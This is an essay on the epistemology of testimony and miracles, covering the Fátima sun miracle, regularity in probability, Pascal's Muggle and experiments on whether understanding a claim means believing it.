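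The probability falls only when we would expect honest witnesses to disagree. In Ahmed's example, if a man really walked on water, everyone in the cells would probably report it, so their agreement is not suspicious in itself. It would be suspicious if hundreds of people in a frightened crowd gave the same account down to the smallest detail.

### One witness with many stories

The opposite case is one person who tells many stories. The philosopher Robert Fogelin, defending Hume, describes a man called Henry who says he keeps meeting celebrities, including Woody Allen in a bookshop, Desmond Tutu on a plane and Osama bin Laden at a disco in Beirut. We might believe one such story, but as the stories add up we stop believing any of them. Fogelin concludes that when a report is improbable enough, we should doubt the witness instead of accepting the event, and he applies this to miracles.

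McGrew works through Henry's case in *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous*. She assigns a prior of 1% to each meeting and 1% to Henry's being an extravagant liar. If the meeting happened or Henry is a liar, there is an 80% chance that he tells the story. Otherwise he doesn't tell it.

| | Before any story | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first meeting happened | 1% | just over 50% | about 2% | just over 1% |
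| Henry is a liar | 1% | just over 50% | about 99% | about 99.99% |

After Henry's first story, it is much more probable both that he met Woody Allen and that he is lying. So a report can lower our trust in a witness and still be evidence for what the witness says, which Fogelin seems to overlook. The second story favors lying, because lying would explain both stories, while a meeting with Woody Allen would not explain a story about Desmond Tutu. If Henry is honest, each new story requires another coincidence. McGrew compares him to someone who wins three lotteries of 100 tickets each. We should suspect that person of cheating more than the winner of one lottery with a million tickets, although the chance of winning fairly is the same.

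McGrew is right that a single miracle report does not have this structure, so Henry's case does not show that a low prior is enough to dismiss it. The structure also does not fit a crowd that reports one miracle, since one event would explain all the reports. But it does apply to a series of reports of similar miracles at different times and places, if one ordinary cause could explain them all.

### What people reported at Fátima

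The best-known modern miracle with a large crowd of witnesses took place at Fátima in Portugal. In 1917 three children said that the Virgin Mary was appearing to them on the 13th of each month, and that she would perform a great miracle on 13 October. About 70,000 people came. According to the usual account, the rain stopped around noon and the clouds opened on a pale sun that people could look at without pain. It spun like a firework, turned the landscape different colours and seemed to fall towards the crowd, who thought the world was ending. After about ten minutes the sun returned to normal.

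The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the evidence at length in *The Fatima Sun Miracle*, published on Astral Codex Ten in October 2025. About 150 people left accounts, and he traced some 60 of these to their sources. On 15 October the newspaper *O Século*, which was hostile to the Church, printed a report in which its correspondent Avelino de Almeida wrote that the sun "made some abrupt unheard-of movements". The parish opened an inquiry that month and took statements under oath. Church officials then looked for educated witnesses, in case the local peasants had been too easily influenced. Five years later the diocese held its own inquiry and asked to hear from people who had seen something different or nothing. In the 1950s an American Catholic, John Haffert, interviewed surviving witnesses about forty years after the events.

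Only two of the writers say plainly that they saw nothing, and about three more are unclear. Alexander guesses that at least nine people in ten saw something. This is plausible, and unbelievers in the crowd had good reason to publicise a failure. But only about one person in 470 left an account, and people who saw nothing had less to write about.

The accounts agree on the general story but differ on the details. Many leave out the falling sun, which is odd if people thought it was about to kill them. Gonçalo de Almeida Garrett, a mathematician, listed six numbered observations and did not mention a fall. A pilgrim from Lisbon saw the colours but said he could not see any rotation. These differences make it unlikely that the witnesses simply copied one story.

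Still, the people at Fátima were not isolated from one another like those in Ahmed's sealed cells. They had come expecting a miracle. Someone shouted that they should look at the sun, and they watched it together while others prayed and screamed. Almeida wrote that immediately afterwards people asked one another what they had seen. The 120 people who swore to a cure at the tomb of Pâris also shared religious expectations, but the crowd at Fátima was, in addition, looking at the same sun through the same clouds.

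### Could they all have been mistaken together?

The sun did not really leave its place at Fátima, since the rest of the world would have noticed. A believer must therefore hold that God gave the crowd a vision or put a bright object in the sky. Dalleur, a philosophy professor in Rome, defended the second idea in 2021. He used photographs and four distant witnesses, the furthest about 34 kilometres away, to estimate where the object was.

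Distant witnesses would be valuable because they did not share the crowd's excitement. But Alexander found problems with all four accounts. In one village, people had prepared smoked glass that morning to watch the sun. A poet's account comes from a writer who interviewed him nearly twenty years later. Another witness was nine years old at the time, and he gave his account about thirty years later. The last, a housewife, knew of the prophecy and had wanted to go. Alexander estimates that 150,000 other people lived within sight of such an object, and only a handful of them reported anything. One woman, whose car got stuck on the way about seven miles from the supposed object, missed the whole event.

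Ordinary explanations have problems too. Writers have proposed a dust storm, ice crystals and other rare weather, but it would be a remarkable coincidence for any of these to arrive on the day the children had named. "Mass hallucination" is a poor explanation, since Alexander could find no confirmed case of thousands of people having the same vivid hallucination at once.

The witnesses may instead have seen the effects of staring at the sun. August Meessen, a physicist at a Catholic university, tried it in 2002. The sun turned into a grey disc, and in a longer attempt he saw pink, blue, red and green around it. He did not see it spin or fall. A German investigator, Stöckl, did see it rotate, after nearly a minute. But the witnesses at Fátima say the effects began almost at once, and scientists who stared at the sun in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries reported little of the kind.

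Alexander found his best clue in similar reports from elsewhere. Large crowds saw the sun spin or change colour at Ghiaie in Italy in 1944, Heroldsbach in Germany in 1949, and Benin City in Nigeria in 2017. At Lubbock, Texas, in 1988, a pilgrim indexed statements from 247 people, of whom 186 reported seeing the sun spin, 75 the Virgin and 64 Jesus. The Catholic Church rejected the apparitions at Heroldsbach and at Necedah, Wisconsin, where some people in the crowd reported a spinning sun in 1950.

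These cases make Fátima more like Henry's stories. A supernatural explanation needs a separate act of God each time, even where the Church says nothing supernatural happened, unless demons caused those cases. An illusion that can affect expectant crowds would explain them all. McGrew warns against dismissing a miracle merely because vaguely similar stories are false, but these reports resemble one another closely. In Ahmed's argument, they show that a shared cause of such reports may be fairly common, which limits how much evidence a crowd of 70,000 can add.

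Alexander proposed that thin cloud and strong expectation together produce an otherwise rare illusion. He took encouragement from a newspaper column by Domingos Pinto Coelho, a Catholic lawyer who saw the miracle on 13 October. Writers on Fátima usually quote the column only in part, but Coelho also wrote in it that he had since looked at the sun through similar clouds and seen the same colours and rotation. Alexander admitted that nobody had observed this illusion in a laboratory, and that he could not explain why people said their soaked clothes had dried.

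### The debate of 2025 and 2026

Alexander's review was part of an argument between the Catholic writer Ethan Muse, who defended the miracle, and the sceptic Evan Harkness-Murphy. Muse replied on his blog, Motiva Credibilitatis, that Alexander's theory collapses as soon as one compares it with the data. Hanania, arguing from the sceptical side in *Fatima and the Sample Size Compensation*, objected that Alexander was too impressed by the number of witnesses.

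In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Fatima*, Alexander discusses a reader's example that supports Hanania's doubts. In November 1978 a rumour spread through Iran that believers would see Ayatollah Khomeini's face in the next full moon. That night, people all over the country cheered from their rooftops and said they could see it, and even a communist journal agreed. An enormous number of people had reported seeing a sign on a date announced beforehand. But people in different cultures have long seen different figures in the moon's dark patches, so few outsiders would take these reports as evidence that anything had happened to the moon.

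Other readers suggested a link with a Buddhist practice of staring at a flame and then concentrating on the afterimage. Daniel Ingram, an experienced teacher of it, told Alexander that the afterimage can spin, change colour and seem to come closer. But the more striking effects usually take many hours of practice, and the readers who tried staring at bright lights or the sun mostly saw effects far less dramatic than those described at Fátima.

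Astral Codex Ten's *Waiting For The Miracle* describes Alexander's trip in April 2026 to Medjugorje in Bosnia, where pilgrims have reported a spinning sun since the 1980s. He had planned to test the power of suggestion by pretending to see the miracle and watching how his wife reacted. Before he could, she told him that she saw it. To her, the sun had become a pulsing disc that changed colour and did not hurt to look at. Alexander looked too and saw only some odd afterimages. She had a white spot in her vision for a few minutes. About two weeks later, at home in California, she saw the sun change in the same way through similar clouds.

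He now thinks that thin cloud can make the sun dim enough to stare at but still bright enough to leave strong afterimages. Tiny, constant eye movements spread these afterimages into a flickering halo around the disc. Longer staring may also cause chromatopsia, which temporarily makes everything look tinted. This would explain why the lawyer José Garrett, who turned his back on the sun at Fátima to check his eyes, found that the landscape was still purple. Garrett took this as a sign that the colour was real, but a tint in his own vision would have followed him wherever he looked.

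The colours are the best test of this idea in the old accounts. If a coloured light had fallen on the whole crowd, people should have seen the same colours in the same order. But one witness lists purple, red and green, another lists violet and then orange, and a third saw only yellow. These differences fit a cause in the eye, since the sequence of colours in an afterimage varies from person to person. However, Garrett also says he heard a man exclaim that a lady was yellow, and then saw that everything had turned yellow. That is harder to explain unless the remark influenced what he saw.

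Muse and others objected that an evening sun in Bosnia is much weaker than the midday sun at Fátima. Alexander replied that a thin layer of moisture after heavy rain could have dimmed the sun at Fátima just as much, and some witnesses there mention a veil of cloud. He still has no good explanation for the spinning, which his wife did not see. She was also only one person, and she knew what to look for. But her experience shows that someone with no wish to become a Catholic can sincerely report the beginning of a sun miracle while the person next to her sees an ordinary sun.

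The children's prediction is still the strongest point on the other side, but it is much less impressive if the crowd saw an illusion of this kind. Suitable clouds might occur every few days or weeks, and the crowd was waiting for a sign and ready to look up. People also reported the miracle when the children had not promised it. The documents collected at Fátima include similar reports from 1918, 1920, 1923 and 1925, although Brown (2026), in *What does an atheist do if they witness a miracle?*, a newspaper column about Alexander's trip, says that the miracle was not repeated there.

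Cameras could provide a kind of evidence that a larger crowd cannot, because the pilgrims' eyes and expectations do not affect what a camera records. In some videos from Medjugorje, people point and shout while the sun looks normal. In others the sun pulses, but a phone adjusting its exposure to a very bright light can also produce that effect. Alexander at first thought a video from the Philippines was better evidence, because the crowd's gasps matched the pulses, but commenters who knew about cameras were sceptical of it too.

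## Whether any conceivable claim is beyond rational belief

People who argue about the sun at Fátima disagree about what the evidence proves, but they mostly assume that some evidence could settle the matter. A short argument suggests that evidence could settle any claim a person can imagine. Whatever we can conceive is possible. Whatever is possible deserves some credence, however small. Strong enough evidence can raise any nonzero credence until the claim is more likely true than false. If every step holds, no conceivable claim is beyond rational belief, and nobody may rule out a resurrection before hearing the witnesses. Each step has exceptions, but most of them do little to help someone who wants to dismiss miracles in advance.

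### What we can conceive and what is possible

In the *Treatise*, Hume accepts as an established maxim that "nothing we imagine is absolutely impossible". A golden mountain could exist because we can form the idea of one, whereas he takes a mountain without a valley to be impossible because we cannot. His doubts about induction rest on the same maxim. We can conceive of the next flame being cold, so no logical proof can rule it out.

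Mathematics is a problem for the maxim. In 1742 Christian Goldbach suggested in a letter to Leonhard Euler that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 20 is 7 + 13. Nobody had proved or refuted this by the autumn of 2026. That autumn, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), the AI model GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker statement, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors. One number of this kind is 8, which is 2 × 2 × 2 and not prime.

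Goldbach conjectured that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. It seems easy to imagine that he was right, and just as easy to imagine a computer finding an enormous exception. But the facts of arithmetic could not have been different, so one of these is impossible, though we don't know which. We therefore seem able to conceive of something impossible.

Hume's defenders can point out that he was writing about what the mind *clearly* conceives. A picture of a computer announcing an exception could equally be a picture of a computer with a faulty program. To conceive of the exception itself, you would have to think of a particular number and see that no two primes add up to it, which nobody can do if there is no such number. This reply saves the maxim but leaves it of little use for finding out what is possible, because we often can't tell whether we are conceiving of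 something clearly until we know whether it is possible.

The American philosopher Saul Kripke found a different kind of exception in his 1970 lectures *Naming and Necessity*. Most people think they can imagine water turning out not to be H₂O. Kripke argued that "water" names the stuff that fills our rivers, and that this stuff is H₂O. A liquid with another composition would not be water, however much it looked and tasted like it. So people are really imagining a world with some other liquid in its rivers, and describing it wrongly. If Kripke is right, it is impossible for water not to be H₂O, yet nobody could have discovered this by thinking alone.

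These cases break a link in the argument, but we can repair it by saying that whatever a person's evidence leaves open deserves some credence, whether or not it could really have happened. In 1750 chemists had good reason to think that water was an element, because nobody had yet broken it down. They were right to give high credence to something that, on Kripke's view, could not have been true. A mathematician may likewise put the chance that Goldbach was right at 99%, although his conjecture is either necessarily true or necessarily false.

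Even when there is a proof, people who know of it only by report can be wrong about what it proves. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, in which a subtraction that never goes below zero replaced the requirement that the two primes add up to the number. The primes 3 and 3 then satisfied the statement for every even number from 6 upwards. A proof checker accepted the result on all six of its checks. The checker was right, since the statement was true, but anyone who believed a report that a computer had verified Goldbach's conjecture would have been wrong.

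### A credence above zero for everything

The next link is the rule that every possible claim should receive a credence above zero, which philosophers call regularity. The British statistician Dennis Lindley named it Cromwell's rule, after a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Lindley said we should leave some small chance that the moon is made of green cheese, because otherwise even an army of astronauts returning with samples of the cheese would not change our minds. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, so prior odds of zero stay at zero.

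The philosopher Abner Shimony gave a betting argument for regularity in 1955, and a blog post, *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018), explains it. Suppose you have zero credence in a claim that could be true. Since your credences set your prices, you may sell, for nothing, a bet on which you must pay £1 if the claim is true. You then lose £1 if the claim is true and break even if it is false, so you risk a loss with no chance of a gain.

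This argument is weaker than the betting argument for obeying the laws of probability, in which a bettor who breaks them loses money whatever happens. Here you lose only if something happens that you are certain will not, and if your credence in it is really zero, you have no reason to mind that prospect. The argument shows that a credence of zero is imprudent if you might be wrong, which is roughly Cromwell's point.

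It also matters what "possible" means. In his lecture slides *Staying Regular?*, Hájek points out that "Clinton is the number 17" breaks no rule of logic, yet surely we can give it zero credence. He thinks the most plausible version of regularity covers only what is a live possibility for the person concerned, roughly whatever she is not certain is false. This agrees with the lesson of Goldbach and water. But he argues that even this version fails.

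### An endless run of heads

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin forever. The chance of ten heads in a row is 1 in 1,024, and the chance of a hundred is about 1 in 10³⁰. An endless run of heads must be less probable than every finite run, so if its probability is a real number, it must be zero. Yet the coin could land heads every time, because that sequence is as possible as any other.

Hájek's example is a dart that lands at random on a line between 0 and 1, with every point equally likely. If each point had a chance of at least one in a million, any million and one of them would together have a chance greater than 1, which is impossible. The same problem arises for any other positive number, however tiny, so each point must have a chance of zero. But the dart has to land somewhere, so something with a probability of zero must happen.

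Defenders of regularity, including the American philosopher David Lewis, reply that probabilities need a larger number system. Mathematicians have constructed systems that contain infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. In 1969 Allen Bernstein and Frank Wattenberg showed that one can give every landing point of the dart the same infinitesimal probability. An endless run of heads could also have an infinitesimal probability.

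The philosopher Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that this does not help. Let *x* be the chance that every toss lands heads. The first toss has a one-half chance of landing heads, so *x* is half the chance that all the later tosses land heads. But an endless run starting with the second toss seems to be exactly the same kind of event as one starting with the first, only a second later. If its chance is also *x*, then *x* is half of *x*, so *x* must be zero, even if infinitesimals are allowed.

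Howson (2019), in *Timothy Williamson's Coin-Flipping Argument*, replies that the two events are not of the same kind. Only one sequence has heads on every toss, but two have heads on every toss after the first, because the first toss may be either heads or tails. The chance of the later run is therefore 2*x*, and the contradiction disappears.

Howson's arithmetic is right, but Williamson had another version of the argument that is harder to answer. A second coin, exactly like the first, is tossed for the first time at the moment of the first coin's second toss, and from then on the two are tossed at the same times. Howson must say that the older coin may have a slightly better chance of landing heads on every toss from then on, merely because somebody tossed it once before. He accepts that infinitesimal chances break such symmetries and thinks this does no harm, since the difference is itself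 infinitesimal. That seems reasonable for a tool for calculation, but it is less convincing as an account of how confident a person should be about two identical coins.

Philosophers also dispute whether there can always be enough infinitesimals. Hájek describes "a kind of arms race" in which one side adds numbers and the other adds possibilities, for instance by throwing the dart at a line that itself contains infinitesimal distances. Alexander Pruss proved that regularity fails whenever the possibilities outnumber the available probabilities. Hofweber (2018), in *Cardinality Arguments Against Regular Probability Measures*, answers that we should choose the numbers to suit the possibilities, since any set of possibilities, however large, has a suitable number system. Hájek objects that standard probability theory fixes the numbers first, and that choosing them case by case would be a different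 theory.

Pruss also objects that the size of an infinitesimal chance is arbitrary, since one could rescale all the infinitesimals and satisfy every plausible constraint equally well. *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes* (2025), which defends regularity, replies that the rescaled versions lie outside the class of functions to which ordinary theorems carry over, and so are not real alternatives.

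Hájek concludes that a rational person can give zero credence to a live possibility. This need not make them dogmatic. In the usual theory, the probability of A given B is the probability of both divided by the probability of B, so nobody can calculate what to believe after learning something that had a probability of zero. For example, the probability that the dart landed on ½, given that it landed on ½, is obviously 1, but the formula gives zero divided by zero. Hájek would start from conditional probabilities instead of defining them by division. Someone who reasons this way can have zero credence that the dart will hit ½ and still believe it did when they see it there.

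None of this is a reason to give a resurrection zero probability. Each point on the line gets zero because there are too many points for all of them to have positive probabilities that add up to 1. That problem does not arise for a resurrection, because there are only two possibilities, that a dead man came back to life or that he did not. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, adds that infinite sequences of coin tosses never come up in scientific practice, and argues that ordinary probabilities can keep as much regularity as science needs.

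### Does Hume give miracles no chance at all?

Earman accuses Hume of this mistake. He takes Hume's "proof" from uniform experience to mean that a miracle has zero probability, in which case no testimony could make any difference. The law of nature would also be certain, because if each case has zero chance of being an exception, there is zero chance of an exception among the first thousand cases, the first million, and so on without limit.

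Earman objects that scientists don't behave as if this were true. They spend years and a great deal of money looking for events that nobody has ever observed, such as the decay of a proton, a particle in the atomic nucleus. In the 1980s physicists in Ohio and Japan watched underground tanks holding thousands of tonnes of water for the flash of light that a decay would cause. A tank of 3,000 tonnes contains about 10³³ protons. If a proton lasted 10³¹ years on average, roughly as the simplest theories of the time predicted, about a hundred would decay in the tank each year. The physicists found none. The search made good sense for someone with a modest credence in the theories, though it would have been pointless for someone certain of the answer.

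Price had made a similar point about a die that has landed on the same face a million times. He says we can expect that face on the next throw, though not with certainty, but have no reason to think the die will never land on another face.

Laplace's rule of succession quantifies this. If we start by treating every possible chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and an event has happened on all of *n* occasions, the chance that it happens next time is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). After a million throws that all show the same face, the chance of a different face on the next throw is about one in a million. The chance that the next million throws all show that face too is only about a half, and the chance that every future throw does is zero.

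So the rule of succession keeps the exception's credence above zero by giving the law a credence of zero. This is just as bad, because no number of observations could then persuade anyone that a law holds without exception. Earman notes the irony that Price ends up more sceptical about induction than Hume. The usual remedy, which the British scientist Harold Jeffreys championed, is to give the law some credence from the start. Suppose we give half our credence to the hypothesis that the die can land on only one face, and spread the rest as Laplace did. After a million throws that all show the same face, the odds are about a million to one that the die can land on no other, and the chance of seeing a different face on the next throw is about one in a trillion. Neither hypothesis is certain, and a single throw could still refute the law.

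Hume had no such calculation, but the charge that he gave miracles zero probability is probably wrong. Millican, in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, points out that Earman's quotation from Hume's letter to Hugh Blair stops just before the remark that some proofs are stronger than others. If a proof meant a probability of 1, Hume could not have set one proof against another, since a miracle and its absence would both be certain. Hume must have used "proof" to mean an argument from experience that leaves no practical doubt when nothing opposes it.

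Earman has the stronger case on a different point. He holds that an adequate theory of evidence must make it possible to establish a UFO landing, a walk on water or a resurrection, and must also explain why most actual reports of such things deserve little credit. Hume wanted both results. But he says only that one proof can be stronger than another and gives no way to calculate how much stronger, so readers have been able to take his "proof" to mean certainty.

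### Credences too small to raise

A credence above zero may still be too small for any evidence to make the claim believable. The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky explores this in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). In his example, a stranger says that our universe is a computer simulation, that he has powers from outside it, and that for five dollars he will use them to save a googolplex of lives. A googol is 1 followed by 100 zeros, and a googolplex is 1 followed by a googol of zeros.

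If you multiply the number of lives by the chance that he is telling the truth, you should pay unless that chance is around one in a googolplex or less. The complexity of his story alone can't easily justify so low a probability. Yudkowsky follows a common rule that halves a hypothesis's prior probability for each bit, or yes-or-no choice, needed to specify it, and a googolplex takes very few bits to specify. He therefore considers a further penalty, suggested by the economist Robin Hanson. Only a few people in any population can be in a position to decide the fate of all the others, so the more lives someone says you can save, the less likely you are to be the person who can save them.

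This lets you keep your five dollars, but it also means you could not believe that the stranger will save a googolplex of lives even if he opened a fiery portal in the sky and people in the next street saw it too. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds, so a hundred bits would overcome a prior of one in 10³⁰, and you can get that many by recording the order of heads and tails in a hundred coin tosses. Overcoming a prior of one in a googolplex takes more than a googol bits.

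Yudkowsky's most generous estimate is that a century of experience could supply a likelihood ratio of 1 followed by 10²⁶ zeros. He assumes that the senses deliver a million bits a second and that each bit has at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of being wrong, but these assumptions give only about 4 × 10¹⁶ zeros. Either figure is far too small. The evidence also has a limit like the one Ahmed found for his witnesses in sealed cells, because however impressive the portal is, there is some chance that all your neurons have misfired to produce the same experience, and that chance is far greater than one in a googolplex.

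The result is worse than refusing to believe a stranger, because it can also mean rejecting scientific evidence. Yudkowsky imagines a physicist who shows you simple equations that fit everything telescopes have recorded about dark energy. If the equations are correct, our descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex of people, and we could prevent this by destroying ourselves. You would then be able to affect all those lives, so you would have to reject the equations, however well they fitted the observations.

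Very small priors do not usually put a claim beyond rational belief. Yudkowsky supposes that the future could contain 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that its fate depends on the hundred billion or so humans who have lived so far. The prior chance of being one of these humans is about one in 10⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, which a person can get by looking around the room. A small prior becomes a problem only when it is smaller than the chance that one's whole experience is a malfunction.

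Yudkowsky's own solution is that someone who saw the portal open in the sky should stop calculating and ask whether the prior was a mistake. People do not see all the consequences of their assumptions, so strong evidence for something they thought absurdly improbable is also evidence that they reasoned badly when they set the prior. The stranger answers that if the portal would persuade you, your prior cannot be so small, and you should pay now. Yudkowsky replies that you have to see the evidence, not just imagine it. He admits that this is logically incoherent and calls the problem wide open.

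*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on an effective altruism forum, argues that the most promising way to justify keeping one's money is to be nearly certain that the stranger is lying or mistaken. Keeping the money is obviously sensible, but that is a reason to *act* in a certain way, and a strange reason to believe something. Perhaps the mistake is multiplying tiny chances by unlimited benefits. If so, we can justify keeping the money without adjusting our credences.

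Laplace's answer to Pascal has the same weakness. If an infinite reward had an infinitely small probability, no evidence could make eternal life credible, even if the dead came back in large numbers to describe it. Laplace's argument justifies great caution about people who make enormous promises, but as a rule for setting priors, it would rule out eternal life before anyone had examined the evidence.

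### Possible claims that defeat belief

Some claims are beyond belief for reasons unrelated to their probability. The English philosopher G. E. Moore noticed how odd it would be to say "It is raining, and I do not believe that it is raining". The statement does not contradict itself. It may well be true of me while I am asleep, and anybody else can believe it about me. But if I believed it, I would believe that it was raining, so the second half would be false.

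My credence in Moore's sentence, "It is raining and I do not believe it," need not be low. If I am in a room without windows and think there is a 30% chance of rain, I do not believe that it is raining, and I know this. So I should be about 30% confident in the sentence. But evidence cannot turn this credence into a belief. If someone comes in with a wet umbrella, I become surer that it is raining, but once I am convinced, it is no longer true that I don't believe it. I can then believe only that it was raining earlier, when I didn't think so.

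"No thinking thing exists" is a more extreme case. There could have been a universe without minds, but anybody who considers the claim has conclusive evidence against it, and nobody could ever collect on a bet that it is true. Hájek uses it against the version of regularity that covers everything that could have been the case. He thinks a credence of zero is at least permissible here, and a positive one seems irrational.

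People can believe some other hypotheses, but doing so undermines their reasons for belief. In some theories of cosmology, the universe lasts so long after the stars have gone out that particles occasionally come together by chance to form a working brain with false memories. Physicists call these Boltzmann brains, after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann. If such a theory predicts vastly more Boltzmann brains than ordinary observers with the same experiences, anyone who accepts it should conclude that they are probably a Boltzmann brain. But then their memories of telescopes and textbooks, which were their only reasons for accepting the theory, are almost certainly accidents.

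The theory might still be true. The physicist Sean Carroll calls such theories cognitively unstable, because they cannot be both true and justifiably believed. More observations do not help, since a brain that formed by chance could seem to remember those too. Most physicists therefore treat a prediction of many Boltzmann brains as a sign that something is wrong with a theory, although the argument shows only that nobody could have good evidence for it.

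A few supernatural claims, if true, would undermine the testimony for them. If a demon constantly altered what people saw and remembered, nobody could rely on witnesses who said they had seen it do so. But someone can accept a report that one man rose from the dead and still trust their own memory, the honesty of most witnesses, and the rule that the dead stay dead in every other case.

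## Experiments on how imagined and reported events come to be believed

Philosophers who ask how much credence a report deserves usually assume that people can understand the report before judging it. Descartes thought the mind can hold an idea without taking it to be true or false, and then accept or reject it. Spinoza thought that understanding an idea already involves accepting it, and that rejecting it is a second step. If Spinoza was right, anyone who understands the sentence "A dead man came back to life" believes it for a moment, and a tired or distracted hearer may never reject it.

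### Does understanding a claim mean believing it?

*Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) compares the mind to a library to show how Descartes's and Spinoza's accounts of belief can be tested. In Descartes's library, librarians put a red tag on fiction and a blue tag on non-fiction, so a book without a tag is one that nobody has read yet. In Spinoza's library, they tag only fiction, which saves work, but a new novel looks like non-fiction until somebody reads it. Once the librarians finish tagging, an outsider can't tell which system they use. If they are interrupted, the librarians in Spinoza's library will mistake fiction for non-fiction, but not the reverse.

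In the first experiment, 35 students thought they were learning words of the Hopi language. They saw 28 sentences with invented words, such as "A twyrin is a doctor", on a screen, and after most of these the word "true" or "false" appeared. Sometimes a tone sounded less than a second later, and the student had to press a button at once. At the end, the students had to say which sentences were true.

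| | Not interrupted | Interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| True sentences remembered as true | 55% | 58% |
| True sentences remembered as false | 22% | 17% |
| False sentences remembered as false | 55% | 35% |
| False sentences remembered as true | 21% | 33% |

Spinoza's library predicts this pattern. But each student saw only two interrupted sentences of each kind, and the rise from 21% to 33% narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

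In the second experiment, women watched videos of smiling men and learned whether each man was really happy. Interrupting the women cut the share of fake smiles they remembered correctly from 65% to 35%, but made no significant difference for genuine ones. The result was the same when the women learned that a smile was fake before they saw it, so a warning did not seem to help them doubt the smile from the start. In the third experiment, 30 students learned facts about an imaginary animal, the glark, then judged sentences about it, some of which they had speed-read a few seconds earlier. They correctly rejected 83% of the false sentences they had not seen, but only 76% of those they had speed-read.

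Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You can't not believe everything you read*, studied decisions with more at stake. Participants read crime reports in which false statements appeared in red, then recommended a prison sentence. Half of them also had to search a stream of numbers for the digit 5 while reading the red statements. These distracted readers recommended about 11 years when the false statements made the crime look worse, and under 6 years when they made it look better. Readers without the extra task recommended about 7 and 6 years, respectively.

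### Later tests of Spinoza's view

Learning that "A twyrin is a doctor" is false tells you almost nothing, since a twyrin could still be anything else. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, suspected that the earlier results depended on sentences of this kind. If you learn that someone is not a liberal, you can remember the person as a conservative and need no "false" tag. They showed 20 Princeton students faces with statements and repeated the interruption. The interruption damaged memory for falsity when knowing that a statement was false told the students little, as with "this person walks barefoot to work", but not when it was informative.

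In their second experiment, 16 students read a statement such as "this person thinks that things turn out for the best", and then had to decide quickly whether a string of letters was a word. They recognised "optimist" and similar words in 626 milliseconds on average when they knew the statement was true, 721 when they knew it was false, and 698 when they did not yet know. If people believed every statement until they had a reason to reject it, as Spinoza held, they should have been about as fast when they did not yet know as when they knew the statement was true. Both samples were small, but later experiments with other methods also found evidence against Spinoza's view.

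What people already know also affects whether they accept false statements. Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann found that readers tended to accept them when they knew little about the subject, as with the claim that toothpaste contains sulphur, but not when they could see at once that a statement was false, as with the claim that soft soap is edible. Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Plausibility matters*, repeated the Hopi experiment with a plan published in advance and varied how plausible the statements were. Participants tended to misremember plausible statements as true, but the pattern reversed for implausible ones, which they seemed to treat as false from the start. This result is the most relevant to miracle reports, because most people who hear them find them implausible.

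Guessing is a further problem. A student who has forgotten whether "A twyrin is a doctor" was labeled true or false still has to answer, and "true" is a sensible guess because most of what people tell us is true. Distraction makes people forget more labels, so they guess more often, even if they never believed the sentence. Gilbert and colleagues anticipated this objection and included sentences that the students had never seen. Students who mistook these for old ones called them false more often than true. But someone who remembers a sentence and has forgotten its label may guess differently from someone who has never seen the sentence.

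The psychologists Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder used a statistical model that separates memory from guessing by estimating how often people remember a statement, how often they remember its label, and what they guess when they do not remember. In one experiment, 65 students learned whether pieces of trivia were true, and distraction impaired their memory for the labels "true" and "false" alike. In another, 86 students did a version of the Hopi task. Their raw scores resembled the original results, but with guessing accounted for, distraction had impaired memory only for the label "true", the opposite of Spinoza's prediction. In both experiments, distracted students were more inclined to guess "true".

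Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, tested whether people mentally tag whichever kind of claim, true or false, they don't expect. They showed 208 adults invented claims about products. Three-quarters of the labelled claims were true for half of the participants and false for the other half. Memory for the two labels did not differ significantly in either group, which fits the Cartesian model, in which people tag both true and false claims.

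Street and Kingstone try to reconcile the findings. In their "informed Cartesian" account, people start out uncertain and, if they have to choose, use whatever clues they have, including the fact that people usually tell the truth. When Street and Kingstone added an "unsure" button, distraction no longer made participants more likely to answer "true".

However, a person can know a statement is false and still let it affect a decision. Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, played recorded crime reports to 74 Belgian students. One voice read the true statements, and another read false ones taken from unrelated cases. The students knew which voice to ignore, yet they judged a criminal more harshly when the false statements made the crime look worse. The effect was as strong in students with nothing to distract them as in those who had to count a verb while listening.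 It was much weaker when the statements were separate items in a list. A connected story may therefore influence people in a way that isolated sentences about twyrins do not.

Spinoza's view that people automatically believe everything they understand, however absurd, now looks wrong. The evidence better supports something like Reid's principle of credulity, on which people lean towards accepting what they hear when it is plausible and they lack the time or knowledge to check it. Spinoza's view still has defenders, though. *Belief*, a recent philosophical paper, cites evidence that people who take in information while distracted later use it as a premise in their reasoning, as they would a belief.

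### Does imagining an event make it seem likelier?

Hume's first theory, in which a belief is a lively idea, suggests that imagining something vividly should bring people closer to believing it. Before the American presidential election of 1976, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. In 1978 he reported that those who had imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than did those who had imagined a Ford victory. He found a similar effect on predictions about a college football team. Carroll explained both results by the availability heuristic, a term the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used for judging how probable something is by how easily it comes to mind.

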